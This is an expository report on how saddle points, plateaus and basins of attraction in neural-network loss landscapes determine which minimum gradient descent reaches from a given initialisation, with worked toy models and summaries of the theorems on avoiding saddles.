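# Saddle points and plateaus in gradient descent: why some initialisations reach a good solution and others a sub-optimal minimum

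## Loss landscapes, gradient descent and critical points

A neural network starts training with random weights, which can determine how well the training ends. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained a network of ten artificial neurons 1,000 times on the same task, changing only the starting weights. In 654 runs, the network ended with essentially no error. In the other 346, it stopped at an average error of 0.022. Every small change to the weights at these points increased the error, so more training of the same kind would not have helped.

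A network's weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in its formula, and $\theta$ denotes the full list of them. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones at $\theta$. The usual choice in this field is the squared error, halved and averaged over many inputs. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a parameter setting and the height is the loss at that setting. This picture is exact for two parameters but only an analogy for a thousand, because the landscape then has a thousand horizontal directions.

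### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Gradient descent, which the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed in 1847, moves downhill on this landscape. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the loss in each parameter and points in the direction of steepest ascent, so each step goes the opposite way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, which machine-learning papers often call the learning rate. The rule uses only the slope at the current point, so a much deeper valley behind the next ridge has no effect on the step.

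Shrink the step size towards zero while taking proportionally more steps, and the jagged path becomes a smooth curve, the gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

Along this curve the loss changes at the rate $-\|\nabla L\|^2$, so it falls wherever the gradient is non-zero and never rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the flow as an idealisation of small-step gradient descent, and a one-parameter example shows that the two get closer as the step size shrinks. For $L = x^2$ starting at $x = 1$, the flow gives $x = e^{-2t}$, which is 0.135 at time 1. Ten steps of gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ cover the same time and reach 0.107, while a hundred steps with $\eta = 0.01$ reach 0.133. Theorists mostly work with the flow because a differential equation is easier to handle than a long recursion.

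Large steps break the match. On the bowl $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Once the curvature $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$ this factor drops below $-1$, and the steps jump back and forth across the bottom, landing higher each time. *Rod Flow* (2026), which studies this limit for neural networks, reports that the largest curvature stays below $2/\eta$ early in training and that the flow is then an accurate approximation. Later the curvature climbs to the threshold and stays around it, and plain gradient flow is no longer a reliable guide. (Large networks also use *stochastic* gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time and so adds noise to every step.)

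### Critical points and the Hessian

Gradient descent and gradient flow both stop at critical points, where the gradient is zero. A critical point can be a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle point, and telling these apart takes second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Moving a small distance $\varepsilon$ from a critical point along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\varepsilon^2$. The loss therefore rises in that direction if $\lambda$ is positive and falls if $\lambda$ is negative. If $\lambda$ is zero, the change depends on higher-order terms.

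Three functions of two parameters $x$ and $y$ cover the cases that matter. Each has a critical point at the origin.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Moving along $x$ | Moving along $y$ | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2 + y^2$ | 2 and 2 | rises | rises | minimum |
| $x^2 - y^2$ | 2 and −2 | rises | falls | strict saddle |
| $x^2 - y^4$ | 2 and 0 | rises | falls, but only at fourth order | non-strict saddle |

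*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) defines a saddle point as a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. A saddle point is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there and non-strict if it has none. Some papers call any critical point with a negative eigenvalue a strict saddle, which includes local maxima. This broader definition does no harm, since the loss also curves downward from a maximum.

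If the Hessian at a critical point has a zero eigenvalue and no negative ones, the Hessian alone cannot show whether the point is a minimum. For example, $x^2 + y^4$ and $x^2 - y^4$ both have eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin, but the origin is a minimum only of the first. *Inertial Newton Algorithms Avoiding Strict Saddle Points* (Castera, 2021) gives another pair with these eigenvalues: $\frac{1}{2}(x+y)^2$, a valley with a flat floor, and $x^3 + y^2$, which decreases from the origin towards negative $x$.

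Strict saddles are also easier to leave than non-strict ones. At a distance of 0.1 along $y$, the downhill slope of $x^2 - y^2$ is 0.2, while that of $x^2 - y^4$ is 0.004, fifty times smaller, so gradient descent takes far longer to leave the second saddle. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. Their proof requires a constant step size below $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is a bound on how fast the gradient can change from place to place. It does not limit how long a run may stay near a strict saddle, and it does not cover non-strict saddles.

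### Minima, basins and plateaus

A local minimum is a point whose loss is no higher than that of any point close by. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere. A local minimum with a loss above that lowest value is sub-optimal (papers also write "spurious" or "bad"). One function shows all of this at once:

$$L(x,y) = x^2 - y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}y^3 + \tfrac{1}{4}y^4 + \tfrac{8}{3}$$

Close to the origin the cubic and quartic terms are negligible, and the surface is again the strict saddle $x^2 - y^2$, raised by $8/3$. Setting the gradient to zero gives two more critical points. The global minimum is at $(0, -2)$, where the loss is 0. The point $(0, 1)$ is a minimum because both Hessian eigenvalues there are positive (2 and 3), but it is sub-optimal because its loss is 2.25.

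Gradient flow started at $(1, -0.01)$ ends at the global minimum, but gradient flow started at $(1, 0.01)$, only 0.02 away, ends at the other minimum, where the loss is 2.25. The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points whose paths end there. In this example the two basins are the half-planes below and above the line $y = 0$. That line is a separatrix, a boundary between basins, and it passes through the saddle.

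Both paths also slow down as they first approach the origin, where the gradient is small, and the loss stays close to $8/3$ until $y$ has grown enough to affect it. A long stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls is called a plateau. Networks show the same sequence. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a four-parameter model, fitted to 100 data points, whose paths first approach a region of near-zero gradient and stay on a plateau there before moving towards a near-optimal fit.

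A plateau and a sub-optimal minimum can look identical on the loss curve for a very long time, but further training helps only on a plateau. To tell them apart, Safran and Shamir continued each of their 1,000 runs until the gradient for every neuron was at most $10^{-9}$, then used exact computer arithmetic to confirm that a true minimum lay within a tiny distance of the stopping point. For the stuck ten-neuron runs, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue averaged 0.03, so the loss curved upward in every direction, though only slightly in the flattest.

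### What "good" means

In most work on saddles and sub-optimal minima, a good solution is one with a low loss. Practitioners also want a network to generalise, meaning to do well on data it was not trained on, and two solutions with equal training loss can differ greatly in how well they generalise.

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels and then, from the resulting weights, on the correct ones. These networks fitted the correct training labels perfectly, as networks with ordinary random starts did, but their accuracy on new images was up to 40% lower. This does not mean that ordinary random starts vary this much, because the start was deliberately bad and standard training aids, such as data augmentation combined with a penalty on large weights, nearly closed the gap. Smaller gaps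 arise without a deliberately bad start. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), changing only the number of examples per training step, from 32 to 2,048, shifted test accuracy by 2.25 percentage points among models that all had 100% training accuracy.

### A small network with a known best answer

Most of the exact results on saddles concern the two-layer network. From here on $x$ stands for an input, a list of $d$ numbers, and no longer for a parameter. The network's output is

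$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a neuron. Its weight vector $w_i$ sets the input direction it responds to, the fixed activation function $\sigma$ makes the response nonlinear, and the readout weight $a_i$ scales it. The two activations that recur are ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which is zero for negative $z$ and equals $z$ for positive $z$, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Many papers fix every $a_i$ at 1 and train only the $w_i$. Others add a constant, called a bias, inside each neuron.

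This formula has symmetries that shape its landscape. Swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged, so a perfect solution with ten different neurons exists in $10!$, or 3,628,800, equivalent copies. With ReLU and trainable readout weights, doubling $w_i$ and halving $a_i$ also leaves the output unchanged. Minima then form connected curves or surfaces rather than single points, so we can speak of the basin of the whole set.

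Training starts from random weights, usually independent Gaussian (bell-curve) numbers with mean zero and some standard deviation $s$. The initialisation scale is the typical size of these weights. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, define it for a two-neuron network as the average length of the two starting vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$. A Gaussian vector with $d$ entries has a length of about $s\sqrt{d}$, so with 100 inputs and $s = 0.01$ the scale is about 0.1. Safran and Shamir started with longer vectors, of length around 1, the same as the weights the network was supposed to find. Li and colleagues instead study very small scales, where the neurons hardly affect one another at first. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how the loss curve tends to alternate between long plateaus and sharp drops when the starting weights are small.

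What remains is the task. In a teacher–student model, researchers fix one network, the teacher, and use its outputs $f^*(x)$ as the correct answers. A second network, the student, trains to reproduce them. The inputs are usually Gaussian too, and theorists like to use the population loss, the average over all possible inputs rather than over a finite data set:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x) - f^*(x))^2\big]$$

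The averaging makes the problem tractable. For two ReLU neurons with weight vectors $w$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the average product of their outputs is

$$\frac{\|w\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is an angle, not the parameter list. The whole loss is a sum of such terms, so when the readout weights are fixed at 1 it depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. The gradient and the Hessian have exact formulas. The sharp corner of ReLU also averages out, except where a weight vector is exactly zero. As a check, when one student neuron equals a teacher neuron of length 1, the three terms of the expanded square add up to $\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} = 0$.

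Teacher-student models are used mainly because their lowest attainable loss is known to be zero. If the student has the same architecture as the teacher, then copying the teacher's weights is always one optimal solution, as *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) points out, and its loss is zero. Any run that settles above zero has clearly failed. With ordinary data the lowest attainable loss is unknown, so a sub-optimal minimum could be mistaken for the best the network can do. Safran and Shamir's stuck runs would be easy to miss if the minimum were unknown. On their ten-neuron task, a network that output zero for every input would have a loss of about 9.7, so a run stuck at 0.022 has learned nearly all of the target, and the remaining loss could seem unavoidable. The population loss also removes the gap between fitting and generalising,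 since a student with zero population loss agrees with its teacher on essentially every input.

Failures of this kind are common even in very small students. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 Gaussian inputs with two coordinates each and counted a run as a success if its loss fell below $10^{-18}$. With randomly drawn ReLU teachers, 1,008 of 1,500 students succeeded when teacher and student each had two neurons, and 725 of 1,500 succeeded when each had four. Tanh students succeeded more often, in 1,479 and 1,000 of 1,500 runs respectively. Success also depended on the teacher. For four ReLU neurons, the count ranged from 467 when the teacher's neurons pointed in similar directions to 972 when their directions were as different as possible.

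## How a saddle point separates nearby starting points

The smallest network with a saddle has one input, one linear neuron and one output. Its input weight is $x$ and its output weight is $y$ (both are parameters in this example), so on the input 1 it returns $xy$. If the correct answer is 1, the loss is

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-xy)^2$$

Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025) use it as their toy example in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks* and call it "the simplest deep neural network".

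The gradient $\big((xy-1)y,\ (xy-1)x\big)$ is zero on the curve $xy = 1$ and at the origin. The loss is 0 on the curve, so every point there is a global minimum. The curve has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. At the origin the loss is ½. Changing both weights by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the same direction lowers it to $\frac{1}{2}(1-\varepsilon^2)^2$, and changing them by $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions raises it to $\frac{1}{2}(1+\varepsilon^2)^2$. The origin is a strict saddle because the Hessian there has eigenvalues −1 and 1.

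Gradient flow on this loss is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-xy)\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (1-xy)\,x$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives a simpler pair. With $u = x+y$ and $v = x-y$,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (1-xy)\,u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -(1-xy)\,v$$

The rate of change of $u$ is a multiple of $u$, so $u(t)$ equals $u(0)$ times the exponential of some number. An exponential is always positive, so $u$ never changes sign, and if it starts at zero it stays at zero.

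On the line $u = 0$ we have $y = -x$, so $1-xy = 1+x^2 \geq 1$. This makes $v$ shrink to zero, and the path runs into the saddle. Every other path misses it. The product $uv = x^2-y^2$ stays constant because one factor grows at the same rate as the other shrinks, and the output is $xy = \frac{1}{4}(u^2-v^2)$. If $u$ is positive and $xy$ is below 1, $u$ grows and $v$ shrinks, which raises $xy$. If $xy$ is above 1, $u$ shrinks and $v$ grows, which lowers it. The path therefore settles on the branch of $xy=1$ where both weights are positive. A path with negative $u$ settles on the other branch, where both are negative.

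The starting points $(0.10, -0.09)$ and $(0.09, -0.10)$ are 0.014 apart, but $u$ is 0.01 at the first and −0.01 at the second. Gradient flow takes the first to about $(1.0005, 0.9995)$ and the second to about $(-0.9995, -1.0005)$, on opposite sides of the plane. The product of the coordinates is 1 at both endpoints, so the two trained networks compute the same function and neither start leads to a worse solution.

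### When the two sides are not equally good

The branching matters when the two sides compute different functions, which can happen even with a single ReLU neuron. An illustrative example is the network $f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, where $x$ is the input and $a$ and $w$ are the weights. The training set has two examples, with target 1 at $x=1$ and target ½ at $x=-1$. The loss is half the sum of the two squared errors.

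The neuron responds to $x=1$ only if $w$ is positive and to $x=-1$ only if $w$ is negative, so it can fit at most one example. Fitting the first leaves an error of ½ on the second, which gives a loss of $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{8}$. Fitting the second leaves an error of 1 on the first, which gives a loss of ½. A neuron that responds to neither example has a loss of 5/8. The lowest possible loss is therefore 1/8.

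For positive $w$ the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-aw)^2 + \frac{1}{8}$. Apart from the constant, this is the loss of the two-weight model, so the sign of $a+w$ never changes while $w$ remains positive. If $a+w$ is positive, the path converges to $aw=1$, where the loss is 1/8. For negative $w$ the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{2}-a|w|)^2+\frac{1}{2}$, and by the same argument with target ½, every path with $a+|w|>0$ converges to a loss of ½.

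The remaining starting points have $a < -|w|$. Here the output weight has the wrong sign, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to shrink $w$. The quantity $a^2-w^2$ stays constant and positive, so $a$ cannot reach zero first. Instead $w$ reaches zero in a finite time, and the neuron is then "dead", meaning it outputs 0 for every input. Because $a$ is negative, turning the neuron on for either example would push the output below zero and raise the loss, so the point is a true local minimum.

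| Start | Where the path ends | Output at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ | Loss | Share of Gaussian starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w>0$ and $a+w>0$ | $aw=1$ | 1 and 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| $w<0$ and $a+\lvert w\rvert>0$ | $a\lvert w\rvert=\frac{1}{2}$ | 0 and ½ | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| $a<-\lvert w\rvert$ | $w=0$, $a<0$ | 0 and 0 | 5/8 | 1/4 |

The start $(a,w)=(0.1, 0.01)$ ends near $(1.002, 0.998)$ with the best loss, 1/8. The start $(0.1, -0.01)$, only 0.02 away, ends near $(0.711, -0.704)$ with a loss of 1/2. The initial losses are nearly equal, 0.6240 at the first start and 0.6245 at the second, so they don't predict this difference. A third start, $(-0.1, 0.01)$, dies after about 0.1 units of time.

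The shares in the last column come from angles. Draw the plane with $a$ across and $w$ up. The three basins are wedges with their tips at the origin, 135, 135 and 90 degrees wide. If $a$ and $w$ are independent Gaussian numbers with the same spread, every direction is equally likely, and the odds are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The spread itself does not matter. Drawing the weights a thousand times smaller moves every start closer to the point where the three wedges meet, but keeps it in its wedge. Smaller weights only make the run take longer to leave the neighbourhood of the origin. So five starts in eight fail at any initialisation scale, and the only remedy within this model is to change the directions of the starts. (Adding neurons is another remedy, but that is a different network.)

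### Stable manifolds and separatrices

The stable manifold of a critical point is the set of starting points whose paths end there. In the two-weight model, the stable manifold of the saddle is the line $x+y=0$. This line is also a separatrix, because paths that start on opposite sides of it end on different branches.

In the ReLU model, the edges of the dead wedge, $a=-|w|$, are also paths that run into the saddle at the origin. A sharp ridge, the half-line $w=0$ with $a$ positive, separates the other two basins. The loss falls on both sides of it, with slope $a$ towards positive $w$ and $a/2$ towards negative $w$. Paths leave this ridge immediately instead of running along it to a saddle, so kinks in ReLU can separate basins without a stable manifold.

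A smooth saddle whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues can separate basins only if it has exactly one downhill direction. Suppose the model has $n$ parameters and the Hessian at the saddle has $k$ negative eigenvalues. To end at the saddle, a path must have no component along any of the $k$ downhill directions. These are $k$ conditions on the starting point, so the stable manifold has dimension $n-k$. A boundary that divides the parameter space in two must have dimension $n-1$, just as a line divides a plane and a surface divides three-dimensional space, so $k$ must be 1.

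Three parameters $p$, $q$ and $r$ are enough to show the difference between one downhill direction and two. The loss $\frac{1}{2}(p^2+r^2-q^2)$ has one downhill direction, $q$. Its stable manifold is the plane $q=0$, and every path that leaves the saddle does so towards positive or negative $q$. The loss $\frac{1}{2}(p^2-q^2-r^2)$ has two downhill directions, and its stable manifold is the $p$-axis. Starting points on a small ring around this axis leave in every direction of the $q$–$r$ plane. Two neighbours on opposite sides of the axis still end up far apart, but the ring connects them without crossing the axis, so the points between them leave in intermediate directions. Where each path ends then depends on the landscape further down.

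*Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape* (2012) proves that, for gradient flow, basin boundaries consist of stable manifolds of saddles, and that the pieces of dimension $n-1$ belong to saddles with one downhill direction. *Calculating Domain of Attraction Boundary of Power Systems* (2026) uses the same dimension count for electrical grids. To find the edge of the region from which a grid returns to its stable state, it is enough to compute the stable manifolds of saddles with one downhill direction, since the others cover none of the boundary's area. The theorem behind this method goes back to Hsiao-Dong Chiang in 1988 and requires, among other things, that the saddles on the boundary have no zero eigenvalues.

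Neural networks usually break that last condition, because their symmetries turn single saddles into lines or surfaces of them. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) extends the two-weight model to $d$ inputs, giving a single linear neuron with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$ that computes $a\,w\cdot x$. The inputs are assumed to be uncorrelated and equally spread, and $\beta_*$ is the weight vector that fits the data best. Every point with $a=0$ and $w\cdot\beta_*=0$ is a saddle, and these points form a flat set of dimension $d-1$ in a space of $d+1$ parameters. Each saddle has one downhill direction, one uphill direction and $d-1$ directions that lead to other saddles. A single saddle attracts only a curve of starting points, but together the saddles attract a surface of dimension $d$, which can separate the starting points on either side because it has only one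 dimension fewer than the parameter space.

Kunin and colleagues found the exact position of this wall. Training with one learning rate for both layers keeps the difference $\delta = a^2-\|w\|^2$ constant. If $\delta$ is zero or positive, the sign of the initial output weight $a_0$ decides which branch of minima the network reaches. If $\delta$ is negative, the sign of the following expression decides:

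$$w_0\cdot\beta_* + \frac{a_0}{2}\left(\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2+4\|\beta_*\|^2}\right)$$

For a given $\delta$, the starting points where this expression is zero lie on a hyperplane through the origin, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. Trajectories from these points follow the separating surface into a saddle. With a single input and target 1, the condition reduces to $a+w=0$, the line from the two-weight model.

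With two inputs, the output weight's initial sign need not match its final sign. Let $\beta_*=(1,0)$ and $a_0=0.1$. From $w_0=(-0.05, 1)$ the expression is about 0.012, and $a$ stays positive. From $w_0=(-0.07, 1)$ it is about −0.008, and $a$ changes sign during training. As in the two-weight model, both networks learn the same function, $\beta_*\cdot x$. With fewer examples than inputs, many functions fit the data perfectly, so the two networks may learn different ones. Kunin and colleagues show that the function a network reaches then depends on $\delta$ and on the direction of the start.

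### Two meanings of "bifurcation"

Papers on this subject often say that paths "bifurcate" at a saddle. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues write of the "bifurcation in weight trajectories" on the two sides of the saddle in the two-weight model. Li and colleagues use the word for two student neurons that first collapse towards the same direction and then separate. In both cases the landscape is fixed and only the starting points differ. This report uses the word "branching" instead.

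In mathematics a bifurcation is a change in the landscape or the dynamics themselves, as some setting of the system passes a critical value. Adding a penalty on large weights to the two-weight model produces one:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-xy)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x^2+y^2)$$

The Hessian at the origin now has eigenvalues $\lambda+1$ and $\lambda-1$. For $\lambda$ below 1, the origin is still a saddle, and there are two minima at $x=y=\pm\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. As $\lambda$ grows, the minima move inward, and at $\lambda=1$ they merge with the saddle. For $\lambda \ge 1$, the origin is the only minimum, so there is only one basin.

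### Why random starts almost never end at a strict saddle

In each of these models, the starting points that lead to the saddle form a line, which has no area, or a surface, which has no volume. Lee and colleagues proved more generally that a random starting point has probability zero of leading to a given strict saddle. Their theorem assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives, that the step size $\eta$ is constant and below $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ bounds how fast the gradient changes, and that the starting point is drawn from a distribution, such as a Gaussian, that gives zero probability to any set of zero volume.

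The proof treats one step of gradient descent as a map, $g(\theta)=\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, which sends each parameter setting to the next. The map leaves critical points unchanged. Close to a critical point, a step multiplies the distance along each Hessian eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. This factor is larger than 1 when $\lambda$ is negative. With $\lambda=-1$ and $\eta=0.1$, for example, every step increases the distance from the saddle by 10% along that direction.

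The stable manifold theorem, a classical result on dynamical systems, implies that all the starting points from which gradient descent stays near a saddle forever lie on a smooth surface. The dimension of this surface is the number of Hessian eigenvalues that are zero or positive. A strict saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue, so the surface has at least one dimension fewer than the whole space and therefore has zero volume.

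The argument so far covers only the neighbourhood of the saddle, but a run may start far away and arrive much later. Lee and colleagues handle such runs by applying $g$ in reverse. If a run converges to the saddle, then after some number of steps it is on the thin surface, so its starting point belongs to the set of points that $g$ carries onto the surface in that many steps. If $g$ sent two different points to the same spot, the distance between them would equal $\eta$ times the size of the difference between their gradients, which is at most $\eta\ell$ times that distance. This is impossible because the step-size limit makes $\eta\ell < 1$, so $g$ never merges two points. It has a smooth inverse, which carries sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. There is one such set of starting points for each possible number of steps, and countably many sets of zero volume together have zero volume,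 so the starting points that lead to the saddle have zero volume in total.

This covers a single saddle and, by the same counting argument, any countable number of them. But a line of saddles contains uncountably many, and uncountably many thin sets can together fill a region, as parallel lines fill a plane. Lee and colleagues left open whether this could happen. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, proved that it cannot. The stable manifold theorem applies in a small ball around each saddle, and a lemma from topology shows that countably many of these balls are enough to cover all the saddles. This extension is essential for neural networks, whose saddles are rarely isolated. For example, the saddles in the model of Kunin and colleagues form a line or a larger flat set whenever there are at least two inputs.

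Panageas and Piliouras also weakened the premise on the gradient. No single $\ell$ bounds the curvature of a polynomial of degree three or more over the whole space, so the original premise excludes even the two-weight loss. It also excludes the loss Lee and colleagues used to illustrate their theorem, $\frac{1}{4}\big(2x^2-2y^2+y^4\big)$. Panageas and Piliouras restrict this loss to a box with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between −2 and 2. The curvature there is at most 11, and with a step size of 1/12 no run that starts in the box leaves it, so the argument still holds.

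The two groups later worked together on *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz, Panageas, Piliouras and others, 2017), which extended the result to other methods that use only gradients, such as updating one block of parameters at a time. In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2025) dropped the bound on the gradient. They proved that for almost every constant step size, however large, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle has zero volume.

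At particular step sizes, gradient descent can reach a strict saddle from a whole region of starting points. Musat and Boumal constructed a smooth loss that equals $\frac{1}{2}(x^2-y^2)$ near the origin and $\frac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2)$ at distances beyond 2. With a step size of exactly 1, every start in the outer region jumps to the strict saddle at the origin in a single step and stays there. After any small change to the step size, the runs land slightly off the saddle and can leave. Gradient descent can also converge to a saddle that is not strict. On $x^3$, a small step size takes any start between 0 and 0.9 down towards 0 but never past it, although the loss continues to fall on the other side.

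A ReLU network trained on a finite data set has a loss with kinks, so none of these theorems applies to it directly. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022) proved a version of the stable manifold theorem that needs less smoothness in *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, and used it for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their conclusion is narrower because it covers only target functions that are straight lines or planes, and shows only that gradient descent avoids most saddles.

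None of this implies that a run ends at a good solution. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent ends at a local minimum if it converges and every saddle is strict, but that could be any local minimum. In the one-neuron model, the starts that run into the saddle have probability zero, yet five starts in eight end at a loss of ½ or 5/8. Safran and Shamir's 346 stuck runs also ended at suboptimal minima.

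Better minima do not always have larger basins. In the one-neuron model, the basins for losses of 1/8 and ½ are exactly the same size. But Panageas and Piliouras suggested that, in problems of practical interest, the size of a basin is "in a sense directly proportional to its quality". Lee and colleagues cite an experiment that gives this view some support. It tested phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements that lack its phase, and gradient descent from 100 random starts reliably matched the solutions of a method that needs much more computation.

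### Large steps can cross the boundary

The results so far on which minimum each starting point reaches assume gradient flow or small steps. With a step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on the two-weight loss multiplies $u=x+y$ by $1+\eta(1-xy)$. This factor is positive when $xy$ is below $1+1/\eta$, so $u$ keeps its sign. Above that value, the factor is negative and the step crosses the separatrix. For example, with $\eta=\frac{1}{2}$, the first step from $(2,2)$ lands exactly on the minimum $(-1,-1)$, while gradient flow from there reaches $(1,1)$.

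Very large steps prevent convergence altogether. In *A phase portrait of gradient descent on a 1-hidden linear neuron*, Gonon, Mușat, Maass Martinez and Boumal (2026) ran gradient descent on this loss from a 101 by 101 grid of starts at a range of step sizes. The region of starts that reach $xy=1$ disappears at $\eta=1$. Close to a minimum, each step multiplies the distance to the curve $xy=1$ by $1-\eta(x^2+y^2)$. Since $x^2+y^2$ is at least 2 on the curve, a step size above 1 pushes nearby points away from every minimum.

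Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the exact limit for each start. For the two-weight loss, and for almost every start, gradient descent reaches a global minimum if the step size is below the smaller of 1 and

$$\frac{8}{s+\sqrt{s^2-16(xy-1)}}, \qquad s=x^2+y^2$$

and does not reach one if it is above. From $(2,2)$ the limit is 2/3, and from $(3,3)$ it is 1/4.

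At a fixed step size, the starts that converge therefore fill a region with a smooth edge. Inside the region but close to its edge, the outcome is unpredictable, because every disc around a point on the edge, however small, contains starts that end at the minima closest to the origin, at minima with arbitrarily large weights, and at the saddle. The starts that end at the saddle still have zero volume, in line with the theorems on saddles. The unpredictability arises because a large step folds the plane onto itself. With $\eta=\frac{1}{2}$, for instance, both $(2,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$ go to $(-1,-1)$. The premise $\eta<1/\ell$ rules out such merging.

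With the penalty on large weights, the boundary between starts that converge and starts that do not becomes a fractal, a shape with fine detail at every magnification. Liang and Montúfar proved that, after accounting for the problem's symmetries, this boundary consists of three smaller copies of itself. For a target of 0.5 and $\lambda=0.2$, they estimate its dimension at 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. There are only two minima in this case, and gradient descent from a start that converges reaches either the nearer or the farther one. Near certain points of the boundary, every disc, however small, contains starts that lead to each outcome. With step sizes below an explicit limit that Liang and Montúfar give, gradient descent always reaches the nearer minimum.

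All of these minima are equally good, so the unpredictability doesn't affect the final loss. It did affect the loss when Liang and Montúfar trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using the same kind of penalty and a large step size. They mapped the loss after 3,000 steps across a random two-dimensional slice of the initial weights. Starts that reached a global minimum, starts that reached a sub-optimal solution and starts that diverged formed intertwined fractal patterns. Similar patterns appeared without the penalty. However, the effect occurs only at step sizes near the limit of convergence. When they varied the step size from one fixed start, the size of the final weights changed smoothly at smaller steps and erratically only at large ones.

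## Why training stalls near a saddle point

Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, but many paths pass close to one, where the gradient is small and training slows. The length of the delay depends on how sharply the loss curves downward at the saddle and how far the path already is from it along the downhill direction.

Let $-\lambda$ be the negative Hessian eigenvalue, so that $\lambda$ itself is positive, and let $z$ be the offset along its eigenvector. Close to the saddle the loss in this direction is a constant minus $\frac{1}{2}\lambda z^2$, so gradient flow gives $dz/dt=\lambda z$. An initial offset $\varepsilon$ grows to $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$ and reaches a distance $\delta$ after a time

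$$T=\frac{\ln(\delta/\varepsilon)}{\lambda}$$

Each tenfold reduction in the offset $\varepsilon$ adds $\ln(10)/\lambda$, or about $2.3/\lambda$, to the escape time. With $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=1$, escape takes 4.6 units of time from an offset of 0.01 and 6.9 from an offset of 0.001.

The two-weight loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-xy)^2$ has $\lambda=1$ at the origin. From the start $(0.10,-0.09)$, the sum $u=x+y$ has to grow from 0.01 to 1. The formula gives a time of 4.6 for this, and the exact flow takes 4.7. At time 2.3 the sum has grown tenfold, but the loss is still 0.498, compared with 0.5 at the saddle. The loss falls to 0.28 at time 4.7 and 0.01 at time 6.2. The sum grows at a nearly constant exponential rate during the wait, but the loss depends on its square, so the loss curve looks flat for most of that time and then drops.

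Long waits at a single strict saddle are rare because the waiting time grows only logarithmically as the starting offset along the escape direction shrinks. With random starting weights, the chance of an offset at least $k$ times smaller than usual is roughly $1/k$, so the chance of waiting at least $T$ longer than usual is roughly $e^{-\lambda T}$. For $\lambda=1$, waiting ten extra units of time requires an offset about 22,000 times smaller than usual.

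Gradient descent with small steps behaves the same way. Each step multiplies the offset by $1+\eta\lambda$, so with $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=0.1$ it takes 49 steps to get from 0.01 to 1. Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2020), in *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, accounted for changes in the Hessian around the saddle. They showed that close approximations of gradient descent paths can leave a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, provided the initial offset along the downhill directions is not too small.

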